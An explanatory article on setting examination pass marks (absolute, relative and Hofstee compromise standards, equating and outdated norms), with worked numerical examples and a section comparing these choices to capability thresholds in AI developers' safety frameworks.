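# Absolute, relative and compromise standards: from examination pass marks to AI capability thresholds

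## What a cut score is and the two ways to fix it

A cut score is the test score that separates two decisions, such as pass and fail. In an examination it is usually called the pass mark, and candidates who score at or above it pass. Choosing a cut score is called standard setting. Examiners can set an absolute standard, based on what a candidate must know or be able to do, or a relative standard, based on how a candidate compares with other people. Some boards use compromise methods that draw on both. Companies and lawmakers now face a similar choice when they decide how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) model may become before it must have extra safeguards.

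Moving a cut score can change many decisions at once. In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered its threshold for classing adults as overweight from a body mass index (a ratio of weight to height) of 28 to one of 25. For someone five feet six inches tall, the threshold fell from about 170 pounds to about 155. This change alone reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight. Michael Kane, then director of research at the US National Conference of Bar Examiners, opened a 2002 article in The Bar Examiner with this case because a new pass mark on a licensing examination can have a similar effect.

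### The competence wanted and the mark that stands for it

Kane separates two meanings of the word "standard" that are often confused. The performance standard is a description in words of the competence that the test is meant to ensure. The cut score is a point on the score scale that represents that description. Kane had earlier called the performance standard the "conceptual version" of the desired competence and the cut score the "operational version", a formulation that the measurement specialist Cizek quotes in *Setting Passing Scores*.

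Kane gives the example of a lifeguard, who must be able to swim out some distance and swim back with an unconscious person. Hardly anyone would dispute that performance standard, but people who accept it can still disagree about how far and how fast the lifeguard must swim and how heavy the person should be, and each answer puts the cut score in a different place. Kane regards this as the smaller of two problems. The larger one is that the performance standard itself can be unclear, as with the mathematics that a high school graduate ought to know. A future engineer needs algebra and trigonometry, while plenty of adults get by on arithmetic. A test of that mathematics has no single purpose from which to derive a level, so even a carefully calculated cut score doesn't represent a clear standard.

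Kane's remedy is to tie the performance standard to a real task and to a specific risk if someone falls short. American fire and police departments once imposed height and weight minimums, and judges threw out many of them because nobody had shown that they were relevant to the job. A minimum aerobic capacity for firefighters, which researchers estimated from the demands of firefighting, is much easier to defend. But because aerobic capacity declines with age, an employer still has to decide how much margin to add.

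### Absolute and relative standards

The terms "absolute" and "relative" go back at least to a 1954 paper by L. Nedelsky on grading multiple-choice tests. Under a relative standard, as Cizek quotes Nedelsky, a student's achievement is adequate "relative to his class or to any other particular group of students". A board might put the cut one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) below the average of this reference group, or fail the lowest 15%. Nedelsky wanted a cut that rested only "on the instructor's judgment of what constitutes an adequate achievement", and called it absolute only in the sense that it made no reference to other students.

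Nedelsky also supplied a procedure in which instructors cross out, in each question, the wrong answers that the weakest passing student should be able to reject. If a question has five options and they cross out two, a student who guesses among the remaining three has a one-in-three chance of getting it right. The sum of these chances over all the questions gives a provisional cut. Nedelsky allowed a final adjustment for the severity of the test, but the instructors had to agree on its size before they knew any student's score, as the extract in Glass (1976), *Standards and Criteria*, shows.

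In a later and simpler procedure, which William Angoff described in 1971, a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent and directly estimates the chance that this person answers each question correctly. In Kane's four-question example, the panel's average estimates are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. These add up to 2, so a candidate needs two correct answers to pass, regardless of how other candidates score.

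Absolute methods can produce very different cuts, so the word "absolute" should not suggest that there is a true cut which a careful panel will find. Glass reports a study by Andrews and Hecht in which the same eight judges used two absolute methods to set a cut for a 180-question professional examination. Nedelsky's method put it at 46% of the questions, while Robert Ebel's method, in which judges sort questions by difficulty and relevance, put it at 69%. Assuming a roughly bell-shaped spread of scores around an average of 90 out of 180, Glass estimated that 63% of candidates would pass under the lower cut and 7% under the higher. The pass rates are Glass's rough calculation, but the two cuts are actual results from the study.

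Glass concluded that such cuts are necessarily arbitrary. In *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, Shepard credits James Popham with the usual reply, that a judgment need not be a whim. Shepard accepts this reply but does not think it settles the objection, because people just above and just below any cut are almost indistinguishable. Both points seem right. Calling a standard absolute means only that it refers to required performance.

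### The meaning of a score and the choice of a cut

In 1963, nine years after Nedelsky, the psychologist Robert Glaser introduced what looks like the same distinction under new names. He wrote that criterion-referenced measures depend on "an absolute standard of quality" and norm-referenced measures on "a relative standard". Fulcher and Svalberg (2013) quote the sentence in *Limited aspects of reality* and warn that the word "standard" misleads modern readers, because Glaser meant actual performance in real-world activities. An earlier chapter by Glaser and David Klaus used the example of a machinist, who may be an apprentice, a journeyman or a master. Each level corresponds to tasks the person can do, and a score is criterion-referenced if it shows which of them a person can do, regardless of how other machinists score.

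The idea came out of a practical difficulty, which Popham recounts in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber crews with methods that compared each trainee with earlier ones, which suited the armed forces because they had a limited number of places to fill. He later worked on teaching materials that their designers revised until nearly every student mastered them. Scores then bunched near the top, so ranking students was of little use, but a report of what they could do was still informative.

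Nedelsky's pair of terms is about how to choose a cut, and Glaser's is about what a score means. Linn (2003) points out in *Performance Standards* that Glaser's idea did not need a cut. A teacher can report that a pupil has mastered 70% of some body of material without setting a pass mark. Still, Shepard recalls that for some time after 1963 people in the field thought pass marks were what distinguished a criterion-referenced test. Glass describes the history of the word "criterion" as "a case study in confusion".

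What a test score means and how the cut score is set are separate questions. In an example adapted from Popham, a spelling test fairly samples the 250 difficult words taught in a year. A pupil who scores 90% can probably spell about 90% of those words, however the rest of the class does. If the school sends the lowest-scoring 15% of the class to extra lessons, the test's content is still as well defined and each score still means the same thing, but the cut is relative because it depends on how the other pupils score.

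This happens in real examinations too. California created a proficiency examination that let students over 16 leave high school early. According to Glass, the state set the pass mark at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors, the score that half of them fall below. Arizona also set a relative cut, though it is harder to spot. The state asked prospective graduates to reach a reading level of "9.0 grade-equivalent units", which is the median score of ninth-graders in September but sounds like a description of reading ability.

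Many writers use "criterion-referenced" to mean "absolute" and "norm-referenced" to mean "relative". This is harmless when describing cut scores, as long as nobody infers the kind of cut score from the content of the test.

### An invented examination and its failure-rate curve

The table uses invented results from a 100-mark examination to illustrate different rules for choosing a cut. For each possible cut, the table gives the percentage of candidates who score below it and so would fail.

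| Cut score | Percentage scoring below it |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2% |
| 45 | 4% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 55 | 14% |
| 60 | 24% |
| 65 | 38% |
| 70 | 55% |
| 75 | 71% |
| 80 | 84% |
| 85 | 93% |
| 90 | 98% |

The failure-rate curve plots these figures with the cut on the horizontal axis and the percentage failing on the vertical axis, and joins the points with straight lines. It can never slope downwards, because raising the cut cannot turn a fail into a pass. Kane points out that once the distribution of scores is known, the pass rate follows entirely from the cut. A board that sets either one therefore sets both, even if it considers only one of them.

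The straight lines give the values between the points. For example, a cut of 62 lies two-fifths of the way from 60 to 65, and the failure rate rises by 14 percentage points between those two cuts, from 24% to 38%. Two-fifths of 14 is 5.6, so 24 + 5.6 = 29.6% of candidates fail at a cut of 62.

With an absolute standard, the panel decides on a mark and reads from the curve how many candidates will fail. With a relative standard, the board starts from the percentage it wants to fail and finds the matching mark. If it wants to fail the lowest 15%, it finds 15% on the vertical axis, between 14% (a cut of 55) and 24% (a cut of 60). Each mark in that range adds 2 percentage points, so the cut is 55.5, which means a candidate needs 56 if the examiners award only whole marks. California's rule, with these candidates as the reference group, would put the cut at about 68.5, because half of them score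 below that.

The steeper the curve, the more candidates are affected by a one-mark change in the cut score. Between 65 and 70, raising the cut score by one mark fails another 3.4% of candidates, or 34 in a group of 1,000. Between 40 and 45, it fails another 0.4%, or four. A disagreement of two or three marks within a panel therefore matters much more in the middle of this scale than at the bottom.

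### The same question for AI models

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer must either add extra safeguards to an AI model or not release it. Safeguards include refusals of harmful requests, monitoring, limits on access, and security for the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. Before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defined a threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that signals a meaningful rise in risk under existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that definition and several of the thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or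 nuclear weapons.

In Kane's terms, that is a performance standard with no cut score. The same assessment found that one of Anthropic's thresholds, on the automation of AI research, had a fairly precise numerical definition but no stated way of measuring it, and that the others had no numbers. These omissions leave a lot to judgment. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold on the acceleration of AI research. The company's filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, bases that finding on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends, much as Nedelsky had to instructors, that evaluators define and agree on thresholds while they design a test, rather than debating them once results are in.

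The threshold can be a fixed level of ability, or it can depend on what other models can do. A fixed threshold would apply to a model that can help a novice build a weapon even if a dozen rival models can do the same, whereas a relative one might apply only if the model gives more such help than anything already available. Relative definitions are already used for related purposes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a system can drop out of the category without changing. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) applies Glaser's distinction to AI and favours fixed standards, arguing that norm-referenced measures need a stable population and that only a few leading models exist at any time. It concedes that a fixed standard requires a much better understanding of the ability in question.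 This argument is about measurement and does not settle which kind of threshold should decide when safeguards apply.

Reaching the cut has opposite consequences in examinations and AI rules. A candidate who reaches it earns permission, for instance to practise law. Under the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes them, a model that reaches a capability threshold triggers stronger controls on security and deployment. Raising the cut therefore makes an examination stricter but an AI rule laxer, since more models fall below the line and avoid the extra controls. A licensing board worries about incompetent candidates who score just above the cut, while an AI regulator has more to fear from dangerous models that score just below it.

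## What absolute and relative standards hold fixed and what they let vary

From one sitting to the next, a relative standard lets the pass mark vary, while an absolute standard lets the failure rate vary. A relative standard is fairer when scores fall because the paper was harder, and an absolute standard is fairer when they fall because the candidates knew less.

### Cuts that follow the group

The simplest relative rule is a quota, such as failing the lowest 15% of candidates, which put the cut at 55.5 on the invented examination. On a much easier examination the cut would be higher, but 15% would still fail.

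Other boards put the cut a set number of standard deviations below the average. The standard deviation is the square root of the mean squared distance of candidates' scores from the average. If we treat every candidate as scoring in the middle of their five-mark band, the invented examination has an average of about 68 and a standard deviation of about 12. A cut one standard deviation below the average is therefore 56, and 16% of candidates fail. That is close to the quota because the invented scores roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution, in which about 16% of scores lie more than one standard deviation below the average.

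For other score distributions, the two rules can give very different results. Suppose 90 candidates score 60 and ten score 90. The average is 63, the standard deviation is 9, the cut is 54, and nobody fails. If instead 90 candidates score 90 and ten score 60, the average is 87, the standard deviation is again 9, the cut is 78, and all ten low scorers fail. This rule always sets the cut one standard deviation below the average, so the percentage failing depends on the shape of the distribution.

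George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting*, applied the standard-deviation rule to 78 fourth-year medical students in Birmingham who had taken a 50-question psychiatry paper. They averaged the scores after leaving out the most extreme 5%, set the pass mark one standard deviation below that average, and failed 12 students, or 15%. They describe the choice of one standard deviation as arbitrary, though common. The method is easy to explain, and it corrects for a hard paper without anyone having to judge how hard the paper was. But students can't know the pass mark in advance, and they could lower it by agreeing to do badly. George and colleagues also object that some students will always fail, however well they do, which is strictly true of a quota and usually true of the standard-deviation rule.

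### Cuts that stay put

Many universities set the pass mark at a fixed percentage, often 60%. Everyone knows the target beforehand. No student's result depends on another's, so the standard is absolute by Nedelsky's definition, although nobody has derived it from a description of what a student should be able to do. It takes more knowledge to score 60% on a hard paper than on an easy one, so a fixed percentage keeps the required marks constant while the competence needed to earn them changes with the questions.

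Angoff's procedure bases the pass mark on the questions. Judges estimate how a barely competent candidate would do on each one, and many panels discuss their estimates and then repeat the exercise. In an example from Cizek, 13 judges rated ten questions twice and arrived at 72.6% and then 73.8%, so a candidate needed eight correct answers to pass. Individual judges' averages still ranged from 63% to 79% in the second round. A harder paper should get a lower pass mark, provided that the judges notice it is harder. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* (McManus, Chis and colleagues, 2014) cites research that gives some reason to doubt that they do. When judges see how earlier candidates performed, they rely too heavily on those figures, and when they don't, their estimates are close to random.

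An absolute standard can be either more lenient or stricter than a relative one. In Birmingham it was more lenient. Seven judges using a version of Angoff's procedure set a cut of 58, and all 78 students passed. But George and colleagues also cite a study by Verhoeven and others in which an Angoff cut failed 56.5% of candidates, while a relative cut, set one standard deviation below the average, failed 10.1%.

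### A harder paper or a weaker group

Suppose every score on the invented examination is five marks lower a year later. The failure-rate curve shifts five marks to the left, and the three rules give the following results.

| Rule | First year | Second year, every score 5 marks lower |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut of 60 | Cut 60, 24% fail | Cut 60, 38% fail |
| Lowest 15% fail | Cut 55.5, 15% fail | Cut 50.5, 15% fail |
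| One standard deviation below the average | Cut 56, 16% fail | Cut 51, 16% fail |

The failure rate at the fixed cut rises to 38% because everyone who would have scored between 60 and 65 now scores below 60. The standard-deviation cut drops by five marks, because taking five marks off every score lowers the average by five and does not change the spread.

If the second paper was five marks harder and the candidates were just as good, the relative rules give the right result, because a score of 50.5 now represents the same ability as 55.5 did before. The fixed cut fails an extra 14% of candidates, or 140 in a group of 1,000, who would have passed the first paper.

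If the paper was no harder and the candidates knew less, the fixed cut correctly failed more people. The quota wrongly passed everyone who scored between 50.5 and 55.5, about 10% of the group, whose performance would have failed a year earlier.

The score distribution alone cannot show whether a test form was easier or the group taking it was better, because either can produce the same scores. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives the example of a 40-question test whose average rises from 27 one year to 30 the next. The second form may have been easier, the second group may have been better, or both.

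Kolen also describes how a candidate could exploit a scale that moves with the group. In the example, a testing programme converts its scores so that the average is 50 in both February and August. A candidate who knows that the August group is stronger can sit in February and earn a higher converted score for the same performance. The programme also cannot tell from the converted scores whether its candidates are improving, because the average is always 50.

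### Linking two papers through common questions

Equating means adjusting scores on different versions of a test for differences in difficulty. It needs information that the two sets of total scores don't contain. A board can get this information by having the same people take both papers, half in each order so that practice and tiredness cancel out. It can also hand out the two papers alternately in the same room, which makes the groups alike apart from chance. Both methods require having the two papers ready at once, and many boards can give only one paper on any date.

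They can instead repeat some questions. NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard reference work, lists this arrangement as "nonequivalent groups with anchor test", where the anchor is the set of repeated questions. In Kolen's example, two 100-question papers share 20 questions. Group A averages 72 on the first paper, and Group B averages 77 on the second. On the shared questions, Group A gets 65% right and Group B gets 75%. Group B is therefore ahead by ten percentage points on identical questions but by only five on the whole papers, so the second paper seems to be about five marks harder, even though its average score was higher.

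The same reasoning settles the invented case, if 20 of its 100 questions appeared in both years and represent the whole paper well:

- If the average on the shared questions also fell by five percentage points, the group is weaker and the paper is no harder. The cut stays at 60 and 38% fail.
- If it didn't change, the paper is five marks harder. A score of 55 now equals the old 60, and 24% fail, as before.
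- If it fell by two points, the group accounts for two of the lost marks and the paper for three. The equivalent cut is 57, which fails 29.6%.

Kolen calls this subtraction a considerable oversimplification and warns that a proper equating method could reverse the conclusion about which paper was harder. Equating depends heavily on the shared questions being representative of the whole paper. He imagines two groups that are equally good overall, each stronger on a different type of question. Both average 75% on a paper divided equally between the types. But if three-quarters of the shared questions are of one type, the groups score 72.5% and 77.5% on them, and the equating wrongly treats one group as better.

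Kolen says that no statistical procedure can adjust perfectly when the groups differ. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* starts from the lack of consensus on which techniques work best under which conditions, and compares 69 of them on data from 1,000 real examinations. Equating carries a cut from one paper to another, whether it was set by a panel or by a quota, but can't determine where the cut ought to be.

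### The record at Maastricht and Groningen

Without equating, a faculty must accept whatever its rule lets vary, and the variation can be very large. Cohen-Schotanus and van der Vleuten (2010), in *A standard setting method with the best performing students*, reviewed past tests at two Dutch universities. Maastricht had used a relative standard on 54 tests, and Groningen had used a fixed cut of 60% on 52.

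| | Cut score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maastricht, 54 tests, relative standard | 15% to 46% | About 17% |
| Groningen, 52 tests, fixed standard | 60% | 17% to 97% |

The steady failure rate at Maastricht is about what a pass mark one standard deviation below the mean produces when scores are normally distributed. At Groningen, the lowest failure rate under the fixed pass mark was roughly equal to Maastricht's usual rate.

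The extremes in both columns are hard to defend. When 97% of a class fails, a hard paper or a badly chosen pass mark is a likelier explanation than almost nobody having learned the subject. A student who passes with 15% may have learned very little, unless the questions were exceptionally difficult or wrong answers lost marks. However, two unusual tests could greatly widen these ranges, and the universities set different tests for different students. The figures are good evidence of how widely results can vary under each rule, but not of which university made fewer wrong decisions about its students. Cohen-Schotanus and van der Vleuten concluded that neither rule was adequate and proposed a compromise based on the scores of the best students.

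The Norwegian article *Hvordan kan strykprosenten ved eksamen stabiliseres* ("How can the examination failure rate be stabilised") explains one way a relative pass mark becomes too low. Students who haven't studied pull down the average, and the pass mark falls with it, which benefits other weak students. In a strong year, a relative pass mark can fail students who know enough.

### When the group changes from sitting to sitting

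These errors matter most when the result decides whether someone may practise a profession. MRCP(UK), the membership examination of the British colleges of physicians, once used relative standards for its written papers. McManus and colleagues argue that such standards are generally unacceptable in high-stakes examinations because a candidate's result depends on how other people perform, and because the method cannot account for changes in the quality of candidates.

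Their figures show such a change within a single year. The first written paper, Part 1, has three sittings a year. From late 2008 the examiners equated the papers, so the pass mark represented the same ability each time. Among UK graduates taking Part 1 for the first time, average pass rates were then 52.0% at the first sitting of the year, 44.4% at the second and 63.8% at the third. McManus and colleagues think the academic calendar explains the difference. New doctors start work in August, the third sitting is the first one open to them, and the better candidates probably take the examination as soon as they can.

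If a quota had passed 54% of this group, its overall average pass rate, at every sitting, nearly 10% of the group would have passed the second sitting without reaching the standard. At the third, a similar share would have failed despite reaching it. A weak candidate would have had good reason to wait for the second sitting, like Kolen's candidate who should choose February.

A fixed pass rate would also have hidden longer trends. If the board had passed a fixed share of first-time candidates from outside the UK, their pass rate could not have risen as it did, from an average of 27.6% before equating to 41.8% afterwards. The examiners at first suspected that the new method had caused the rise, but their analysis showed that it began in about 2007, before they introduced the method. They concluded that these candidates had probably improved, for reasons they could not identify.

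Burr, Whittle and colleagues (2016), in *Modifying Hofstee standard setting for assessments that vary in difficulty*, reply that relative standards are unfair only if performance varies significantly between cohorts, which they consider unlikely. They tested this on first-year medical students at Nottingham, in cohorts of 237 to 263. They used 31 questions, with 73 correct options in total, that had each been answered by three to six cohorts over seven years. For each correct option they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the spread between cohorts divided by the average, and the mean was 3.8%. For an option that 70% of students chose on average, that is a typical difference of less than three percentage points.

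The Nottingham cohorts differed by roughly as much as random samples from one unchanging population would. With samples of about 250, chance alone would give a coefficient of variation of about 4% on a question that 70% of the population can answer. When a class like these scores five marks lower, a harder paper is a far more likely cause than a weaker class, and it is reasonable for the cut score to drop with the marks.

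The two papers disagree less than their general statements suggest. A university exam is taken by a whole year of medical students, whom the university selects and teaches in much the same way each year, while MRCP(UK) candidates come from many countries and choose when to sit. Burr and colleagues themselves exclude resits, where the candidates are fewer and weaker than a full cohort, and they prefer an absolute standard where candidates must demonstrate clearly defined competences. The argument for a relative cut depends on evidence that the group is large and stable. A board can collect that evidence by reusing questions, but it wouldn't show that 15% is the right proportion to fail.

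### A cut taken from one group and then frozen

A board can also take its cut from one reference group and keep it for later groups. Suppose the invented board fails the lowest 15% in the first year, which puts the cut at 55.5, and then drops the quota and carries that mark forward by equating. On an equally hard paper the cut stays at 55.5, so about 25% fail if the second-year group is five marks weaker, and fewer than 9% fail if it is five marks stronger. Later candidates don't affect the cut, so from the second year onwards it works as an absolute standard, although its level still comes from a decision about how many people should fail in the first year.

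MRCP(UK) works in much this way. The examiners chose the second Part 1 paper of 2008 as their base and fitted a Rasch model, which puts question difficulty and candidate ability on the same scale. In its basic form, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a is the candidate's ability and b the question's difficulty, so a candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. The examiners rescaled the numbers so that UK graduates had an average ability of 500 with a standard deviation of 100. On this scale, the base paper's pass mark corresponded to 521.

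That figure has been the pass mark at every later sitting that McManus and colleagues describe. On average, a third of the questions in each Part 1 paper are old ones of known difficulty. The examiners use these to put the new questions and candidates on the same scale, then convert 521 into the percentage of correct answers it represents on that paper. Every candidate, from the UK or elsewhere, must reach this percentage. Every couple of years a panel repeats an Angoff exercise as a check, and the board may change the standard, though it had not done so by 2014. Part 1 scores also predicted Part 2 scores slightly better, with the correlation rising from 0.605 to 0.623, though the comparison is between different years.

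The pass mark of 521 is now applied without reference to pass rates, but an old decision about how many doctors should pass helped to shape it. The board chose the pass mark for the base paper with a rule that combined Angoff judgments with limits on the pass rate, and it based those limits on results from the years when the examination used relative standards.

### Norms that go out of date

A fixed reference group causes a different problem when people describe later results as though the group were current. The best-known case is American school tests of the 1980s. Publishers gave each new test to a national sample of pupils, the norm group, and for years afterwards reported every pupil's score as a percentile of that sample. The 50th percentile was the "national norm", which schools and newspapers usually called the national average.

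John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, wondered how his state could be above the national norm when its college entrance scores were among the lowest in the country. His *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (Cannell, 1987) reported that no state was below the norm at the elementary level. The evidence is strong for the 32 states that tested pupils statewide, all of which were above the norm. In the other 18, he telephoned the largest school districts, and in each state most of those he reached said they were above it. Of the 3,503 districts he had results for, 2,857, or 82%, were above the norm. The often-quoted figure of 90% is his estimate for the whole country.

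A few states were exceptions, with a grade or a subject below the norm, and *Normed Tests Skewed To Find Most Pupils 'Above Average'* (Rothman, 1987) lists Detroit, Chicago and Cleveland among the large districts that reported below-average scores. But even West Virginia's third-graders, who had the lowest third-grade mathematics scores of any state on one widely used test, were at the 54th percentile on the publisher's norms. Cannell's follow-up survey in 1989 found 83% of 5,143 elementary districts above the norm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges*, the only two states not reporting above-average scores, Louisiana and Arizona, had recently changed tests.

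Nearly everyone can beat an old average, and a modest improvement can move most people above it. On the invented examination, the median score is 68.5. If a later group does five marks better on an equally hard paper, about 66% of them will score above 68.5.

The publishers said this had happened. Education Week (1988) reported a study by one of them, CTB/McGraw-Hill, which compared pupils tested in 1987 with the 1981 national sample and found real gains. Cannell blamed inaccurate norms and teachers who taught the questions. Schools often used the same test for years, and pupils in the norm group had received no special preparation. His best argument against the publishers was that if ageing norms were the whole explanation, about half the pupils should fall below the norm in a test's first year. Yet Arkansas and Oklahoma, both low on other measures, scored in the 60th percentiles on a test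 that its publisher had normed only the year before.

Some of the improvement seems to have been an illusion. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* describes a 1990 follow-up by Linn, Graue and Sanders, which suggested that the gains of the late 1980s were "partially spurious" and that results from an independent national assessment did not support them. When Washington, D.C. replaced a 17-year-old test with a five-year-old one in 1986, its elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points. The new test had both newer norms and unfamiliar questions, so the drop alone can't show how much old norms or familiar questions had raised the earlier scores.

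Cannell wanted publishers to compute new norms every year. Company officials said they did so every five to seven years, while Cannell put it at every eight to ten. School officials objected to the cost and to the loss of any measure of progress. Chester Finn, an assistant secretary at the US Education Department, told Rothman that annual norming would be like redefining the pound whenever you gained weight, so that you always weighed 162. CTB/McGraw-Hill had already begun to offer a "rolling norm" based on the previous year's results, alongside its older norms.

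Whether an old norm needs replacing depends on its use. A school that wants to give extra lessons to pupils who are behind their contemporaries needs a current reference group, because it will miss many of these pupils if it uses an old one. A state that has adopted an old median as the minimum for a diploma can keep it indefinitely, as long as pupils haven't seen the questions. More pupils may pass each year, but the diploma still requires the same performance.

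## Hofstee's method step by step

Equating needs an earlier paper, so a board can't use it when examining a subject for the first time. In 1983 the Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee proposed a method for that situation, in which, as Cizek quotes him, there is no agreed information on how hard the paper is, how good the course was or how much the students prepared. Hofstee thought that a pass mark rests on political as well as cognitive premises. He asked judges for limits on both the pass mark and the failure rate, then used the candidates' scores to find a pass mark within those limits.

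### The four questions

Each judge answers four questions:

1. What is the highest cut score you would find satisfactory, even if every candidate reached it?
2. What is the lowest cut score you would accept, even if no candidate reached it?
3. What is the highest failure rate you would tolerate?
4. What is the lowest failure rate you would accept?

The "even if" clauses are there because people suspect that a pass mark was too low when everyone passes and too high when everyone fails. A judge who answers 65 to the first question thinks that a score of 65 shows enough knowledge that the pass mark would not be too low even if the whole class reached it. A judge who answers 50 to the second question thinks that anyone below 50 ought to fail, however many people that is.

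Cizek's module has "lowest" in both questions about the cut, which must be a slip, because the calculation also needs a highest cut. Other accounts give the first question as it appears above. Korte (1987), in *A Comparison of Four Methods for Setting C min. and C max*, a Michigan State University dissertation, takes the wording from Shepard and asks for a score that would still show mastery if the whole class achieved it. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, also ask for a maximum cut.

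The board then averages the judges' answers to each question, which leaves it with four numbers.

### The line and its crossing with the curve

Suppose the judges of the invented examination give average limits of 50 and 65 marks for the cut, and of 5% and 30% for the failure rate. On the graph of the failure-rate curve, the board marks one point at the lowest cut and highest failure rate (50 marks, 30%) and another at the highest cut and lowest failure rate (65 marks, 5%). The board joins these points with a straight line, and the cut is the score at which the line crosses the curve.

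Call the lowest and highest cuts c₁ and c₂, and the lowest and highest failure rates f₁ and f₂. The line is then

f = f₂ − (f₂ − f₁) × (c − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

With the invented limits this becomes f = 30 − (25/15) × (c − 50), so the line falls by about 1.67 percentage points per mark. At a cut of 55 the line is at 21.7%, above the 14% of candidates who would fail. At 60 it is at 13.3%, below the 24% who would fail, so the line and the curve cross between these two cuts. In that range the curve rises by 2 percentage points per mark, so its equation is f = 14 + 2 × (c − 55). Setting the two expressions for f equal gives a cut of 57.1, with 18.2% of candidates failing.

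The testing specialists Mills and Melican, whom Korte quotes, describe the points on the line as acceptable combinations of a cut and a failure rate. The higher the cut, the lower the acceptable failure rate. Given the candidates' scores, only the combinations on the curve are possible, so the point where the line and the curve cross is the only combination that is both acceptable and possible.

The judges give four separate limits, but nobody asks them whether they accept the points on the line. On the invented examination, every cut from 50 to 62.1 satisfies all four limits, with between 8% and 30% of candidates failing. The straight line is a sensible convention for picking one of these cuts, but a board that preferred 53 or 61 could cite the same four answers in support.

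### How far the cut moves

When every score is five marks lower, the curve shifts left and the line doesn't move. They now cross at a cut of 54.4, with 22.7% failing. The next table compares Hofstee's method with two rules that would have given the same result in the first year.

| Rule | First year | Second year, every score 5 marks lower |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut of 57.1 | Cut 57.1, 18.2% fail | Cut 57.1, 29.9% fail |
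| Lowest 18.2% fail | Cut 57.1, 18.2% fail | Cut 52.1, 18.2% fail |
| Hofstee | Cut 57.1, 18.2% fail | Cut 54.4, 22.7% fail |

Hofstee's method changes both the cut and the failure rate, but it moves the cut less than a quota would and the failure rate less than a fixed cut would. If the second paper was five marks harder, the right cut was 52.1, and the method wrongly fails about 4.5% of the candidates, where the fixed cut would have wrongly failed 11.7%. If the class was weaker, the right cut was 57.1, and the method wrongly passes about 7.1%, where the quota would have wrongly passed 11.7%. The board accepts a moderate error in either case to avoid a large one in one of them. That is reasonable on a first test, when the board cannot tell the two cases apart, but equating the papers is better once the board can do it.

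The steepness of the line determines how the adjustment is split between the cut and the failure rate. Suppose that near the crossing the curve rises by s percentage points per mark and the line falls by m. If all scores drop by d marks, the cut drops by d × s/(s + m). Here that is 5 × 2/(2 + 1.67), or 2.7 marks. If the line is very steep, the cut hardly moves and the standard is almost absolute; if it is nearly flat, the cut drops by almost the full five marks and the standard is almost relative. Judges who name a narrow range of cuts and a wide range of failure rates produce a steep line, probably without realising that this makes the standard more absolute.

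Changing one limit at a time has less effect than might be expected:

| Limits | Cut | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| As above (cuts 50 to 65, failures 5% to 30%) | 57.1 | 18.2% |
| Highest failure rate 50% instead of 30% | 59.2 | 22.4% |
| Lowest failure rate 0% instead of 5% | 56.5 | 17.0% |
| Lowest cut 45 instead of 50 | 56.1 | 16.2% |
| Highest cut 70 instead of 65 | 58.0 | 20.0% |

This limits how far a single extreme judge can move the cut. If nine judges out of ten would tolerate 30% failing and the tenth would tolerate 100%, the average rises to 37% and the cut rises by less than one mark. But even if the whole panel goes from tolerating 30% to tolerating 50%, the cut rises by only two marks. Burr and colleagues cite a 2014 article by Tavakol and Dennick that lists this insensitivity among the method's problems. Korte, who found the same property in real data, called it robustness.

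### When the line misses the curve

Sometimes there is no crossing, which can happen at either end of the line. Cizek reports that the measurement specialist Richard Jaeger found this possibility disconcerting.

Suppose every score on the invented examination is 20 marks higher. At the highest acceptable cut, 65, only 4% of candidates fail, which is below the judges' minimum of 5%. Lower cuts fail even fewer, so the whole curve between 50 and 65 lies below the line. Suppose instead every score is 15 marks lower. Now 38% fail at the lowest acceptable cut, 50, which is above the judges' maximum of 30%. Higher cuts fail even more, so the whole curve in that range lies above the line.

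Because the failure-rate curve never slopes downwards, the line misses it only when no cut satisfies all four limits. If the line and curve don't cross, these candidates' scores rule out the combination the judges asked for, and the board has to give up at least one of the limits.

Korte describes four ways of doing so when too many candidates fail. The table applies them to the invented examination with every score 15 marks lower.

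| Remedy | Cut | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the highest failure rate and lower the cut until it holds | 47.1 | 30% |
| Extend the line upwards until it meets the curve | 48.2 | 33.0% |
| Use the lowest acceptable cut | 50 | 38% |
| Raise the highest failure rate, here to 45%, and redraw the line | 51.2 | 41.9% |

The differences can be much larger on a real test. One of Korte's panels limited the cut on a school reading test to between 24 and 28 marks, and the district's superintendent limited the failure rate to between 15% and 35%. But 53% of the pupils in the trial scored below 24, which is above the 35% limit. In the order of the table above, the four remedies gave cuts of 20, 22, 24 and 26, and failure rates of 31%, 40%, 53% and 66%. For the last remedy, Korte had raised the maximum failure rate to 75%. The choice of remedy alone could double the number of pupils who failed.

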